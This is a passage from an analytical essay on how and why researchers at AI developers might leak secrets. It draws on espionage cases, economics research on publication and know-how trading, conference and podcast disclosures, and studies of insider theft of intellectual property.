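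At the October briefing, Teixeira showed off much as he did online, but in front of people who could judge whether he should have known the answers. When they questioned him, he said the information was classified but also available from open sources, which investigators did not believe. A manager at an AI developer might have even more trouble spotting such a person, since an engineer who asks detailed questions about another team's work often looks like a very good employee.

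The unit had also encouraged this curiosity. Under a scheme called "know your why", it invited its computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general thought the briefings were improper. They contained more secret material than the specialists needed, and they made it harder for colleagues to object when a specialist wanted to know more. Many people at Otis already assumed that anyone with a clearance could read whatever was on the network.

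More security training would probably not have helped. Teixeira completed courses on unauthorised disclosure in March 2022 and March 2023, and leaked during both periods. In December 2022 he told his online friends that he was "breaking a ton of UD regs", meaning the rules on unauthorised disclosure. Of 199 colleagues who gave inspectors feedback, 80% found the training ineffective and wanted group discussions instead.

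Technical limits looked more promising, because they would have worked regardless of Teixeira's motives. On night shifts he and two others were alone in the building, and each could spend hours unsupervised. Nobody monitored what they printed. An account that let him repair the network without opening the reports on it would have stopped most of what he did, if the Air Force could have built one. His unit might also have been more suspicious if it had known about some negative facts investigators found during his background check, but the clearance system did not routinely share such details with a person's unit.

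The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for failing to stop him. It removed the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Those penalties may make supervisors elsewhere fear staying silent more than overreacting.

### Kiriakou and Bergersen

John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, is harder to classify. In 2007 he spoke publicly about the agency's treatment of prisoners after the September 11 attacks, and he later spent about two years in prison. His supporters think the government punished him for exposing torture. The American Conservative's *Why Trump's Next Pardon Should Be CIA Whistleblower John Kiriakou* called for a pardon on that ground. FAS's *Rep. Moran Urges Presidential Pardon for John Kiriakou* reports that Representative James Moran had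 earlier asked President Obama for one, calling Kiriakou a hero and a whistleblower.

But Kiriakou was convicted of disclosing the name of an undercover officer. A wish to expose torture explains his public statements much better than it explains that disclosure. That doesn't prove he was vain. Someone whom journalists treat as an expert may pass on a name because he enjoys the role, wants to be helpful, or thinks it will advance a story he believes in. Kiriakou had also left the CIA before he went public, so the agency could no longer protect what he already knew by limiting his access.

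Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon weapons analyst in Herbig's study, gave a friend information about American arms sales to Taiwan. The friend was secretly passing it to China. Bergersen knew that he was breaking the rules for a friend, but he did not know which government would benefit. The partnership he expected in the friend's consulting firm was an effective incentive because it would have rewarded his expertise as well as bringing him money. Such an offer lets a handler pay someone without asking him to think of himself as a spy.

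### Who was listening

These four men had different audiences, and AI researchers meet all of them.

| Audience | Case | What the insider stood to gain | A similar situation in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Teixeira | Admiration and company | Discussing an unreleased model in a group chat |
| The press | Kiriakou | Attention to a cause, and possibly the role of expert | Telling a reporter about a dangerous experiment |
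| A prospective employer | Morison | A full-time job | Answering technical questions in an interview at a rival |
| A disguised foreign handler | Bergersen | Money and a partnership | Advising a consulting client who hides whom he works for |

Teixeira resembles an AI developer's support staff more than its researchers. Someone who maintains servers and posts screenshots of an unreleased model to a fan forum would be doing much what he did. A researcher who talks about a training method is usually describing her own work, so she doesn't need to run hundreds of suspicious searches, and monitoring for unusual access would never detect her. If her listeners are also researchers, unlike Teixeira's gamers, they can recognise how good the work is, which makes their admiration worth more to her. Some of them can also use the method at their own companies.

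Kiriakou's situation could arise at any developer where employees worry about safety. A rule strict enough to stop an employee from disclosing secrets to look like an expert could also stop her from reporting something the public ought to know. Not everyone who talks to a journalist does so out of vanity, though a leaker's stated cause may not be the real motive.

Foreign intelligence services can use professional flattery without offering a partnership. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, used an invitation to give a talk to approach an American aviation engineer. Accepting such invitations is an ordinary part of a researcher's job, and the researcher may have no easy way to learn who is behind them. Bergersen, by contrast, took money from his friend and had good reason to know that something was wrong.

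Morison's case is the closest match. He was talking to someone who understood his field, wanted particular information, and might hire him. AI developers recruit from one another, so a researcher can be in that position without doing anything improper. She may also gain by saying a little more than she should, as Morison did when Wood asked about Severomorsk. The Navy could prove what Morison had sent because he left a fingerprint on a photograph and his letters on a typewriter ribbon, but a researcher who answers an interviewer's question from memory leaves no such evidence.

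## Why showing what one knows pays the person who shows it

A researcher can gain from saying too much even if she is neither vain nor disloyal. Her best work may be secret, and the people who could hire her, fund her or admire her can't judge it unless she tells them something about it. If she does, her employer bears most of the harm. Economists and sociologists studied this problem in other fields decades before anyone trained a language model.

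### Arrow's paradox

Information is hard to sell, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". If the seller holds it back, the buyer has to guess its value, perhaps from the average value of similar information in the past, which would undervalue unusually good information.

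A job candidate can prove her ability to a rival firm by explaining how she solved a hard training problem, but the firm can then use the solution without hiring her. Similarly, a founder can convince an investor to fund him by describing his method, though the investor could instead back someone else who uses it.

A patent avoids the paradox because its owner can describe an invention and still stop others from using it. But patenting a method also publishes it, so patents don't help a developer that wants to keep its method secret. Arrow doubted that the law could fully protect something as intangible as information, because it is hard to say where one idea ends and a similar one begins. He also noted that information spreads when staff move between firms.

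People often reveal only part of what they know, such as a result without the method, and hope the listener can't work out the rest.

### Credit as pay

Academic scientists mostly avoid the paradox by giving their discoveries away in return for credit. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1988) described recognition by qualified peers as the coinage of science. Pay, promotion and research funds all follow from it. Scientists care so much about priority because a scientist makes a discovery her own by publishing it before anyone else does. In the seventeenth century, many still kept their results secret. Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's new journal, persuaded them to disclose their results by guaranteeing them public credit.

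An AI researcher who finds a method can't get credit for it if her employer forbids publication. If a rival finds and publishes the same method next year, the rival gets the credit. She therefore has a reason to tell people soon, even if she tells only a few friends whose opinion matters to her.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure what permission to publish is worth. He surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, and compared each person's offers with one another. His sample contained 66 people and 166 offers. Comparing salaries across firms would have been misleading, because firms that allow publishing tend to employ abler scientists, who earn more anyway.

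Across the whole sample, salaries were about the same whether or not the job allowed publishing. But when Stern compared offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed it paid about a quarter less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so the difference was roughly $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

The estimated pay gap is large but shaky. Stern had usable salary data for only 123 offers, and more than 90% of jobs allowed publishing, so the result depends on the dozen or so offers that did not. The gap was smaller and only marginally significant when he left out university jobs. He adjusted for promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options, but jobs that forbid publishing may differ in other ways.

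A later paper, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates and found that they varied greatly in how much they valued publishing. Some would hardly give it up at any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to stop publishing. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates when they could publish, so a firm that let them publish would not get them at a discount. These candidates were describing what they would accept, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, but the sample is much larger than Stern's.

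A developer could hire people who don't care about publishing, but Sauermann and Roach suggest in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 young life scientists, that such a firm would probably end up with less able researchers. They might not be more discreet either. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about science for its own sake and more about salary. Someone like that may not care about seeing her name on a paper and still gain from impressing an interviewer.

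Publishing can help scientists get better jobs. In a 2011 working paper, Sauermann and Roach reported that some scientists published partly to move to higher-paying positions. An employer who lets such scientists publish may keep them happy for a while and then lose them.

### Apple's change of policy

Apple used to ban its AI researchers from publishing, to protect anything that might go into a future product. According to Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, the ban made it harder for the company to attract top talent and led some people to wonder whether it was at the cutting edge. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), an interview study, likewise describes researchers who took Apple's silence as a sign that its work had not got far. One would expect this from Arrow's paradox, since outsiders who can't see the work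 have to guess how good it is and may underestimate it.

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, required his researchers to publish. He said that if you hire scientists and forbid them to talk about their work, "you basically ruin their career", according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. LeCun was competing with Apple for the same people, which gave him an interest in saying this.

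In December 2016 Apple gave in, and its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference in Barcelona that the company would start to publish its research. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that the goal was to attract and retain talent. Apple's first paper, on training image recognition with simulated pictures, came out later that month.

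Apple's managers, who knew more about their hiring than anyone outside, evidently believed that secrecy was driving recruits away. It is unclear how many they lost because of it. Cult of Mac mentioned that AI students, who wanted data to work with, may also have been deterred because Apple collected less data about its customers than its rivals did.

Opening up had risks. Apple also gave a presentation at an invitation-only meeting during the conference, and reporters had the slides within three days, according to *Apple's Covert Machine Learning Strategy Takes a Step Out of the Shadows* (Feldman, 2016). Apple did not explain how it would decide which research to publish or keep secret.

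Industrial AI researchers still publish only some of their work, aim for prestigious venues and take longer over it than academics do, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). A researcher may therefore get public credit for one project but not for a better one.

Showing what one knows matters most for people who are not yet well known. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in June 2026. Shazeer also co-wrote the transformer paper. A rival could tell that both were good without hearing any secrets. A younger researcher whose best work is unpublished has less to point to, so hinting at that work would do more for her chances of being hired.

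### Engineers who help their rivals

Employees can share some information with competitors without harming their employers. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Staff at ten routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would usually help if the information wasn't vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to return the favour. Von Hippel included the eleventh firm, Quanex, because it didn't trade know-how.

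He explained the practice with a simple model. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A firm earns R from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and an extra amount, D, if the rival doesn't have it.

- If both firms share, each earns 2R.
- If neither shares, each earns R + D.
- If only one shares, it earns R, and the silent firm earns 2R + D.

Sharing beats mutual silence when R is greater than D, that is, when having the know-how matters more than being the only one to have it. Each firm could still do better in a single exchange by taking without giving, but firms that expect to deal with each other again have a reason not to cheat.

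Aerospace engineers' behaviour fits the model. They told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and resumed after the award. A rival had no time to solve the problem for itself during the competition, so D was temporarily large.

In AI, a fix for a common software fault probably has a small D. An unpublished training method that gives a developer months of lead time has a large D, and sharing it would be a bad trade for the developer. But an engineer decides in the moment what to say, and she may misjudge D or have her own reasons for sharing. Von Hippel suggested that engineers may trade partly to make themselves more attractive to other employers. One minimill had been earning an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a particular shape. Its sales department was furious when production staff explained the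 technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which apparently ended the advantage.

### What a hint is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher hopes to join a rival firm, and an offer would be worth $2 million more to her than staying. She can raise her chance of getting it by five percentage points if she hints at an unpublished method, so the hint is worth $100,000 to her on average. The hint costs her current project $5 million because the rival catches up sooner. She owns 0.01% of the project, so her share of the loss is $500.

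She comes out $99,500 ahead, while the project's other owners lose almost $5 million. Now suppose that the project has a 2% chance of finding out. To deter her, it needs a penalty large enough that 2% of it outweighs $99,500:

penalty needed = (her gain − her share of the loss) ÷ chance of detection

That comes to $4,975,000, or about $5 million. Losing her job would count towards it, but few employees could pay the rest.

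| What changes | Her gain from the hint | Her share of the loss | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $500 | $4,975,000 |
| Chance of detection rises to 20% | $100,000 | $500 | $497,500 |
| She owns 1% of the project | $100,000 | $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| She owns 2% of the project | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Recognition at work makes staying worth $1 million more to her | $50,000 | $500 | $2,475,000 |
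| A prize that outsiders can see cuts the hint's effect to one point | $20,000 | $500 | $975,000 |

Better detection makes a big difference, but it is hard to achieve when the evidence is a remark in a conversation. Larger shareholdings work for founders and perhaps a few senior staff, but they can't work for everyone, because no more than 50 people can each own 2% of the same project. Arrow saw a similar problem with managers who own little of the company they run. He thought profit sharing and prestige could only partly make up for it.

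Recognition that makes an employee's present job more attractive can leave her with less to gain by leaving, and recognition that outsiders can see can reduce her need to hint at what she knows. Programmes that reward secret work can aim for either effect. Recognition also combines well with detection. If staying is worth $1 million more to her and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty needed to deter her falls to $247,500.

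The project would gladly pay her $100,000 to keep quiet, since the hint costs it 50 times as much. But it could not tell whether she had kept quiet, and it would have to make the same offer to everyone else who knew the method.

Very large penalties could also silence employees who want to warn the public. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that frustration was growing among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they could say.

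### When discretion pays

The example treats the researcher as someone who cares only about money. Many people would keep a confidence even if telling would earn them much more than $99,500, because they like their colleagues, believe in the project or think that telling would be wrong. They need no penalty to deter them. The minimill engineers seem to have followed such a norm, helping with ordinary problems but withholding vital information. But the evidence comes mainly from their managers, who may have overestimated how careful their staff were.

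Discretion can also be good for a career. As von Hippel put it, "no one wants to hire someone with a penchant for betrayal". An interviewer who hears a candidate give away her employer's secrets may reasonably wonder whether she would give away his too. If enough interviewers think this way, a hint lowers her chance of an offer, and keeping quiet is in her own interest as well as honest. But reputation is a weaker safeguard against hints than against outright betrayal, because an interviewer may not realise that a casual remark was confidential and may just think that she knows her field.

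## Conference talks, papers and product launches

At a conference, a researcher speaks to the people whose opinion of her matters most, and many of them work for rivals. Her employer has usually approved her slides, but not how she presents them, the answers she improvises or what she says at dinner.

### What a talk reveals besides its slides

An attentive rival might learn something from a 20-minute talk about a method that the speaker's employer published months ago, even if nothing on the slides is secret.

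| Source | What happens | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | She spends 12 of her 20 minutes on how her team filters its training data | Her employer thinks the filtering matters more than the model's design |
| Answers to questions | Someone asks whether the method works in larger models, and she says, "We stopped worrying about that" | Her team has tried it, and it works |
| Omissions | Her team presented three papers on a topic last year and none this year | The topic has become either valuable or hopeless |
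| Corridor conversation | Over coffee she tells a friend which of two designs to avoid | The friend can skip an experiment that failed |

Omissions are hard to interpret, since a topic may disappear just because the person who worked on it has left. But they can still be useful. During the Second World War, a Soviet physicist guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb when papers on fission vanished from their journals. Corridor conversations probably reveal the most, because the listener can ask questions until he understands.

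When a researcher says something revealing, such as "We stopped worrying about that", her employer may have approved the statement, or she may have let it slip while hastily answering an unexpected question. It may also have been elicited, for example by a man who praised her work for ten minutes because he wanted to copy it. Someone who hears only the remark can't tell which happened, but the remedies differ. A better reviewer would catch more of the bad approved statements, and rehearsing awkward questions would prevent some slips. To resist elicitation, she needs some idea of who is asking and why.

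### An invitation to lecture in China

Xu Yanjun was a career officer and deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he sought the secrets of leading aviation companies from at least December 2013, using aliases, front companies and universities. He often arranged for an expert to visit China, with travel costs and a stipend paid, to give a presentation at a university. While intelligence officers took the expert to dinner, Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied the computer in the expert's hotel room.

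In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received one of these invitations. GE made a composite engine fan module that no other company had managed to duplicate. The engineer gave the talk two months later and met Xu there. After the trip, the FBI continued the correspondence with Xu, posing as the engineer.

In January 2018 Xu asked for information about "system specification, design process". With GE's cooperation, he received a two-page company document labelled as proprietary. The next month he asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer and discussed meeting in Europe. He travelled to Belgium on April 1 with cash and photographs of the engineer, and police arrested him. An American jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors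 did not charge the engineer, as FLYING's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage* reported.

An invitation to lecture flatters an expert by treating him as an authority, which Herbig would count as private recognition. It also arouses little suspicion, because universities regularly invite experts to speak and often pay their expenses, whereas a stranger who asks for a design document has to explain himself. Accepting seems to carry little risk because the speaker chooses the material. By the time the host asks for something more specific, he is an acquaintance who has paid for the flight and listened to the talk. Questions are a normal part of the visit, and an expert who refuses to answer them may look rude or ignorant.

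Xu's requests did become bolder in this way. But he was writing to the FBI by then, so they show what he wanted, not how much a real engineer would have given him. The case is good evidence of one officer's methods, which a jury examined at trial, but it reveals little about how many such invitations AI researchers receive.

An intelligence service could easily find AI researchers to invite, because AI conferences publish the names of their speakers, usually with their employers and subjects. Xu gave an agent in Chicago, Ji Chaoqun, the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji supplied background reports on them. Checking the slides would also not have protected the computer in the hotel room, so speakers are safer travelling with an empty laptop.

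### Nvidia and the size of GPT-4

Developers can also lose control of a secret that a supplier knows. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an estimated 10,000 people in a keynote a year later that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights).

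Huang's presentation also included a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into smaller networks and uses only some of them at a time. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) cited a post by Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher and former OpenAI intern, that gave the same size for GPT-4. Fan added that 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips could train it in 90 days.

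The number had circulated since June 2023, when George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. That makes 1.76 trillion in total. The podcast's own notes, in Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023), described the discussion of GPT-4 as "mostly rumor". The following month Patel and Wong (2023) published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, or about 1.78 trillion in total. The two accounts gave similar totals but different designs, and the design would have been more useful to a rival.

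At most, then, Huang confirmed a rumour. How much rivals could learn from that depends on where Nvidia got the figure. Suppose a rival's engineer thought before the keynote that the rumour was 60% likely to be true (odds of 3 to 2). If Nvidia was three times as likely to use a true figure as a false one, the odds rise to 9 to 2, or about 82%. But if Nvidia took the figure from the press because it made a convenient example, the engineer's estimate should stay at 60%.

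Fan's post could have revealed more. Running 2,000 chips for 90 days uses 4.3 million chip-hours, and an expert who knows the chip's speed can use that to estimate the computation needed to train the model. Here too, though, Nvidia may have calculated the figures from the model's rumoured size. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied them. GPT-4 was already a year old, so a rival would have gained little lead time even if the figures were accurate.

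Nvidia had a good commercial reason to mention GPT-4. Huang was telling his audience that larger models would need larger chips, and a famous model made the argument more convincing. OpenAI's staff rules don't apply to a supplier's keynote, so OpenAI would have had to rely on its contract with Nvidia to protect the number.

### The number in a withdrawn Microsoft paper

*CODEFUSION* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) described a program-writing model with only 75 million parameters that performed about as well as much larger ones. The researchers worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. In a table comparing their model with nine others, they listed ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as having 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had not published GPT-3.5 Turbo's size, and the older GPT-3 had 175 billion.

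The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* treated the model size given in *CodeFusion* (2023) as a "leak" and concluded that OpenAI had presumably compressed GPT-3 massively. Commenters on the paper's Hugging Face page wondered whether the number was a typing error. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had relied on an article they had failed to cite. The number remained available, as a commenter soon found an archived copy.

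If the explanation is true, the researchers had no secret to disclose. A sceptic could object that Microsoft would have wanted such an explanation even if the figure was right. But the researchers had no obvious need for inside information, because they tested ChatGPT by giving it five examples with each task, which any customer could have done. Copying a number from the press into an empty table cell is also an easy mistake.

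"CodeFusion: A Pre-trained Diffusion Model for Code Generation" listed ChatGPT's size as 20B parameters. The paper argued that a small model could compete with large ones, and its table already included GPT-3 at 175 billion, so a reviewer could have replaced "20B" with "not public" without weakening the argument.

A developer also has trouble correcting false leaks without confirming true ones. If OpenAI denied every wrong figure and ignored every right one, people would soon learn to treat its silence as confirmation. Ignoring them all is safer, though some false figures then go uncorrected. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from OpenAI's silence about Nvidia's figure.

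### An xAI engineer on a podcast

In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, talked at length on the *Relentless* podcast about his work, including "human emulators", AI systems meant to do the jobs of office workers. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Testing 'Employees' That Aren't Human*, he said xAI was already using some of them, that they appeared on its organisation charts, and that staff sometimes didn't realise they weren't human. Ghori said colleagues had come to ask him why a member of his team was not in that day, dev.ua reported. He also said xAI had sped up construction of a data centre by using temporary licences intended for carnivals.

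Ghori left xAI within days of the podcast. Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer* found no clear evidence that the podcast was the reason, and xAI, Musk and Ghori did not answer its questions. The interview was a leak only if the details were secret and xAI had not approved what he said. If xAI had approved it, the company may have regretted doing so.

His motive is also uncertain. He had been advertising jobs on his team shortly before he left, so he may have wanted to make the work sound exciting to recruits. That would have helped xAI as well as his own reputation, and an engineer in this position can easily convince himself that his employer would approve.

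The interview was unusually frank about problems. Wayt and Holmes noted in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers* that people rarely hear about the hiccups AI start-ups face when they build such products or use them internally. A rival could learn from those difficulties, but the press mostly picked up plans and working practices rather than training methods. By March, xAI had reportedly paused the project, Macrohard, after its new leader left (Fortune, 2026), so a rival that had hurried to copy it might have wasted its money.

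Podcasts are especially hard to review. A company can check slides line by line, but a long conversation with a friendly host has no script, and the host wants stories that listeners haven't heard before.

### How much firms learn at conferences

These cases show what people have said in public, but not whether other firms used it. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) tests whether firms make more use of research after attending the same conference as the scientists who did it. It covers 6,846 computer science conferences from 1996 to 2010 and 4,800 firms that presented papers at them or sponsored them. It counts a firm as having used a paper if the firm cited it in a patent within five years.

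Firms choose conferences on subjects they already care about, so they would have cited some of the papers anyway. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore compared the papers at each conference with those at up to two others that the firm had not joined. These were in the same year and field, and were similar in size and quality. Across 7.6 million pairs of a firm and a paper, the firm cited the paper in about 17 of every 10,000 pairs on average, and being at the same conference was associated with about 12 more per 10,000.

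Even so, scientists might have chosen a conference because they had some connection with the firm. To deal with this, Baruffaldi and Poege used direct flights, since airlines don't choose routes based on which papers a firm will later cite. A direct flight made a paper about seven percentage points more likely to be at the firm's conference. Using only the differences in attendance that flights explained, they estimated that a shared conference led to about 30 extra citations per 10,000 pairs.

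That is a large effect compared with the average of 17, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 7 to 54. It also applies mainly to scientists whose travel plans depend on flights, and firms may find these scientists harder to meet elsewhere.

Firms that did more at a conference appeared to learn much more:

| What the firm did at the conference | Estimated extra citations per 10,000 pairs |
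|---|---|
| Presented one paper | 1, statistically no different from zero |
| Only sponsored it | 36, statistically no different from zero |
| Presented two to four papers | 87 |
| Presented five or more papers | 197 |
| Presented at least one paper and sponsored it | 298 |

Some of these firms cite more research anyway. Firms that both presented and sponsored cited about 90 papers per 10,000 pairs on average, compared with about 10 for those that presented a single paper. The differences in the table are bigger than that, but they may still exaggerate the benefit of taking part, because the flights affected which scientists attended, not how much effort a firm made. A firm may send more people to the conferences where it is best able to learn.

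The study also cannot cleanly separate talks from meetings, because scientists who present papers at a conference also meet people there. Some findings suggest that meetings matter. After taking part in the same conference as scientists, firms were more likely to cite the scientists' earlier work, which was already available, and to write papers with them. The increase in citations was also much larger in later papers by people who had presented at the conference than in papers by others at the same firm. Personal contact would explain these findings, but a good talk could also lead a listener to look up the speaker's older papers.

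The study is indirect evidence about AI secrets. It measured how firms used published papers, mostly by academics, and a firm that learned a secret method and kept it secret would leave no patent citation to count. Baruffaldi and Poege argue that face-to-face conversation conveys unpublished information and tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words), but they measured neither. The effect they did measure seemed somewhat larger when the paper came from another firm, but the difference was only weakly significant, and it was no longer significant once they controlled for other characteristics of the paper's authors.

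### Parties, recruiters and investors

Today's AI conferences offer many chances to talk. The two best-known machine learning conferences are ICML, which met in Vancouver in July 2025, and NeurIPS, which met in San Diego that December. Most of what outsiders know about their social side comes from anecdotes.

Heath missed NeurIPS, so for *The AI industry's biggest week* he asked people who had gone for their impressions. They told him about an invitation-only cruise for 200 researchers, investors and other AI personalities. One of its organisers praised the "free conversation" on board. A trading firm, G-Research, took a very small group of researchers to a restaurant with three Michelin stars. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon complained of invitations to parties with about 750 people in a house. He also thought that "you can learn more from twitter than from literally being there".

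Goldman (2025) reported in *I've spent the week at one of the world's top AI research conferences* that recruiters at ICML held private evening events for candidates, while investors walked the halls by day and paid for open bars at night. She found researchers "incredibly kind about explaining their work to a curious journalist". That kindness is good for science and journalism, but it would also help someone posing as a journalist.

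None of these people described anyone revealing a secret. When Heath asked about the most talked-about topic, some attendees, including a researcher at OpenAI and a former DeepMind engineer, named continual learning, which would let models keep learning after their main training. Others named robotics or reinforcement learning. One attendee said people at the previous year's meeting had been obsessed with reinforcement learning after OpenAI launched its o1 model. A rival could hardly plan its research from such a list. Brian Wilt, head of data at the self-driving company Waymo, said his friends had mostly discussed how much research leading developers were doing and probably not publishing.

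The papers are also old by the time people present them. Attendees at an earlier NeurIPS in New Orleans told The Information that they had not come for the research. Authors had submitted their papers by May for a December meeting, and one attendee said this made the papers ancient news in machine learning. The latest results were therefore more likely to come up in conversation than on a poster. That is a reason for rivals to go to the parties and for developers to worry about them, but it doesn't show how much anyone learns there.

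### What the speaker's employer gets back

Baruffaldi and Poege's results suggest that a developer that kept its researchers away from conferences would lose much of what they could learn from others. In interviews with the pair at two conferences, staff from more than 20 firms spoke of giving something back to a community they had learned from. Some firms reviewed papers internally before submission, mainly to check that the work was good enough to protect their reputation. These reviewers could also look for secrets.

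Going to conferences is cheap by the standards of AI companies. Google had 75 papers at NeurIPS in 2017, and Baruffaldi and Poege estimated that it spent about $260,000 on the conference, including sponsorship, travel and staff time. In 2025, according to Goldman, Meta was offering some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A strong presence at a conference may easily be worth the money if it helps win over one good recruit or collaborator.

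A developer doesn't have to present its most valuable methods to attract recognition, recruits and investors. A good paper on a less sensitive subject gives the developer's researchers something to discuss and shows that they are competent. Even a government that wants to protect a technology can be selective. In 1982, for example, American officials had some papers withdrawn from an optics conference. But choosing a safe topic won't prevent researchers from letting secrets slip in conversations between talks.

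The exchange may be less favourable to a leading developer than these results suggest. Baruffaldi and Poege studied a period when most of what firms heard at conferences was open academic research. If other leading developers now hold back their best results too, a researcher may hear little that her employer doesn't already know, while her own remarks are unusually valuable to others there. But the study also found that firms with more scientists learned more from conferences, probably because they were better able to attract and use good ideas. A large developer can therefore gain a lot from academics and lose a lot to a rival at the same conference.

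## Job interviews and recruiting

A job interview gives a researcher an even stronger reason to show what she knows than a conference does. Someone who could greatly raise her pay asks her to describe her best work, and her current employer usually doesn't know about the interview. The interviewer may have no interest in secrets and ask only because past work is a good guide to what a candidate can do. But Arrow's paradox applies here too, because the work that would impress him most may be work she has promised not to discuss.

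Secrets and skills can move in four ways when people change jobs:

| What happens | Example | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate shows secrets to win a job | She explains why her team's last training run failed | Her slides, if she made any |
| A recruiter reveals plans to win a candidate | He says she would lead a new team working on long-term memory | Usually none |
| An employee takes files on leaving | She copies source code to a private account | Download records, and perhaps the files themselves |
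| Skill moves in someone's head | She can tell early on when a training run is going wrong | None |

A candidate who reveals an employer's secrets in an interview is leaking, and an employee who takes files to a new job is committing theft. A recruiter may have his employer's permission to describe its plans, and then the only question is whether the employer was wise to give it. Moving to a rival and taking only one's skills is lawful, and most people who change jobs probably do no more than that. Researchers and courts know most about stolen files because files are the easiest to trace.

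### Two patterns of theft

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 cases that American prosecutors took to court. In 27 of them, an "entitled independent" acted mainly alone and took information to a new job or his own business. In the other 21, an "ambitious leader" recruited insiders to steal for a larger plan, such as launching a competing product.

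The entitled independent's story has four steps:

1. **Ownership.** He puts time into a product and comes to think of it as his. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One of the researchers met an employee who seemed likely to become a thief and whose employer had told him that his work had saved it "millions of dollars".
2. **Refusal.** His employer turns down his request for a raise, a promotion or a move, and he becomes less loyal.
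3. **An outside offer.** He looks for another job. Once he has an offer, he has a use for his employer's information.
4. **Copying.** Shortly before he leaves, he copies files that he already has permission to open. He plans little and often acts as if he were doing nothing wrong.

An ambitious leader's recruits begin in much the same way, but they are usually motivated by the promise of a greater reward, not by a refused request. The plan also takes more work, because in about half of these cases the main insider could open only some of the files he wanted and had to get more access or find colleagues who had it. The head of one department at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, then submitted everyone's resignation over a weekend. They all started at a competitor the following week.

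| | Entitled independents (27 cases) | Ambitious leaders (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Took material from their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Had helped to develop what they took | 37% | 62% |
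| Actively deceived their employer | 22% | 43% |

The figures support the story most clearly on timing. Across both groups, 56% stole within a month of resigning, and 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing company. An employer that reviews a departing employee's last few weeks of downloads would therefore have a fair chance of finding a theft, though it would miss some earlier ones.

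A refused request is much less typical. Only a third of the entitled independents showed any dissatisfaction, so most apparently had no request refused or kept quiet about it.

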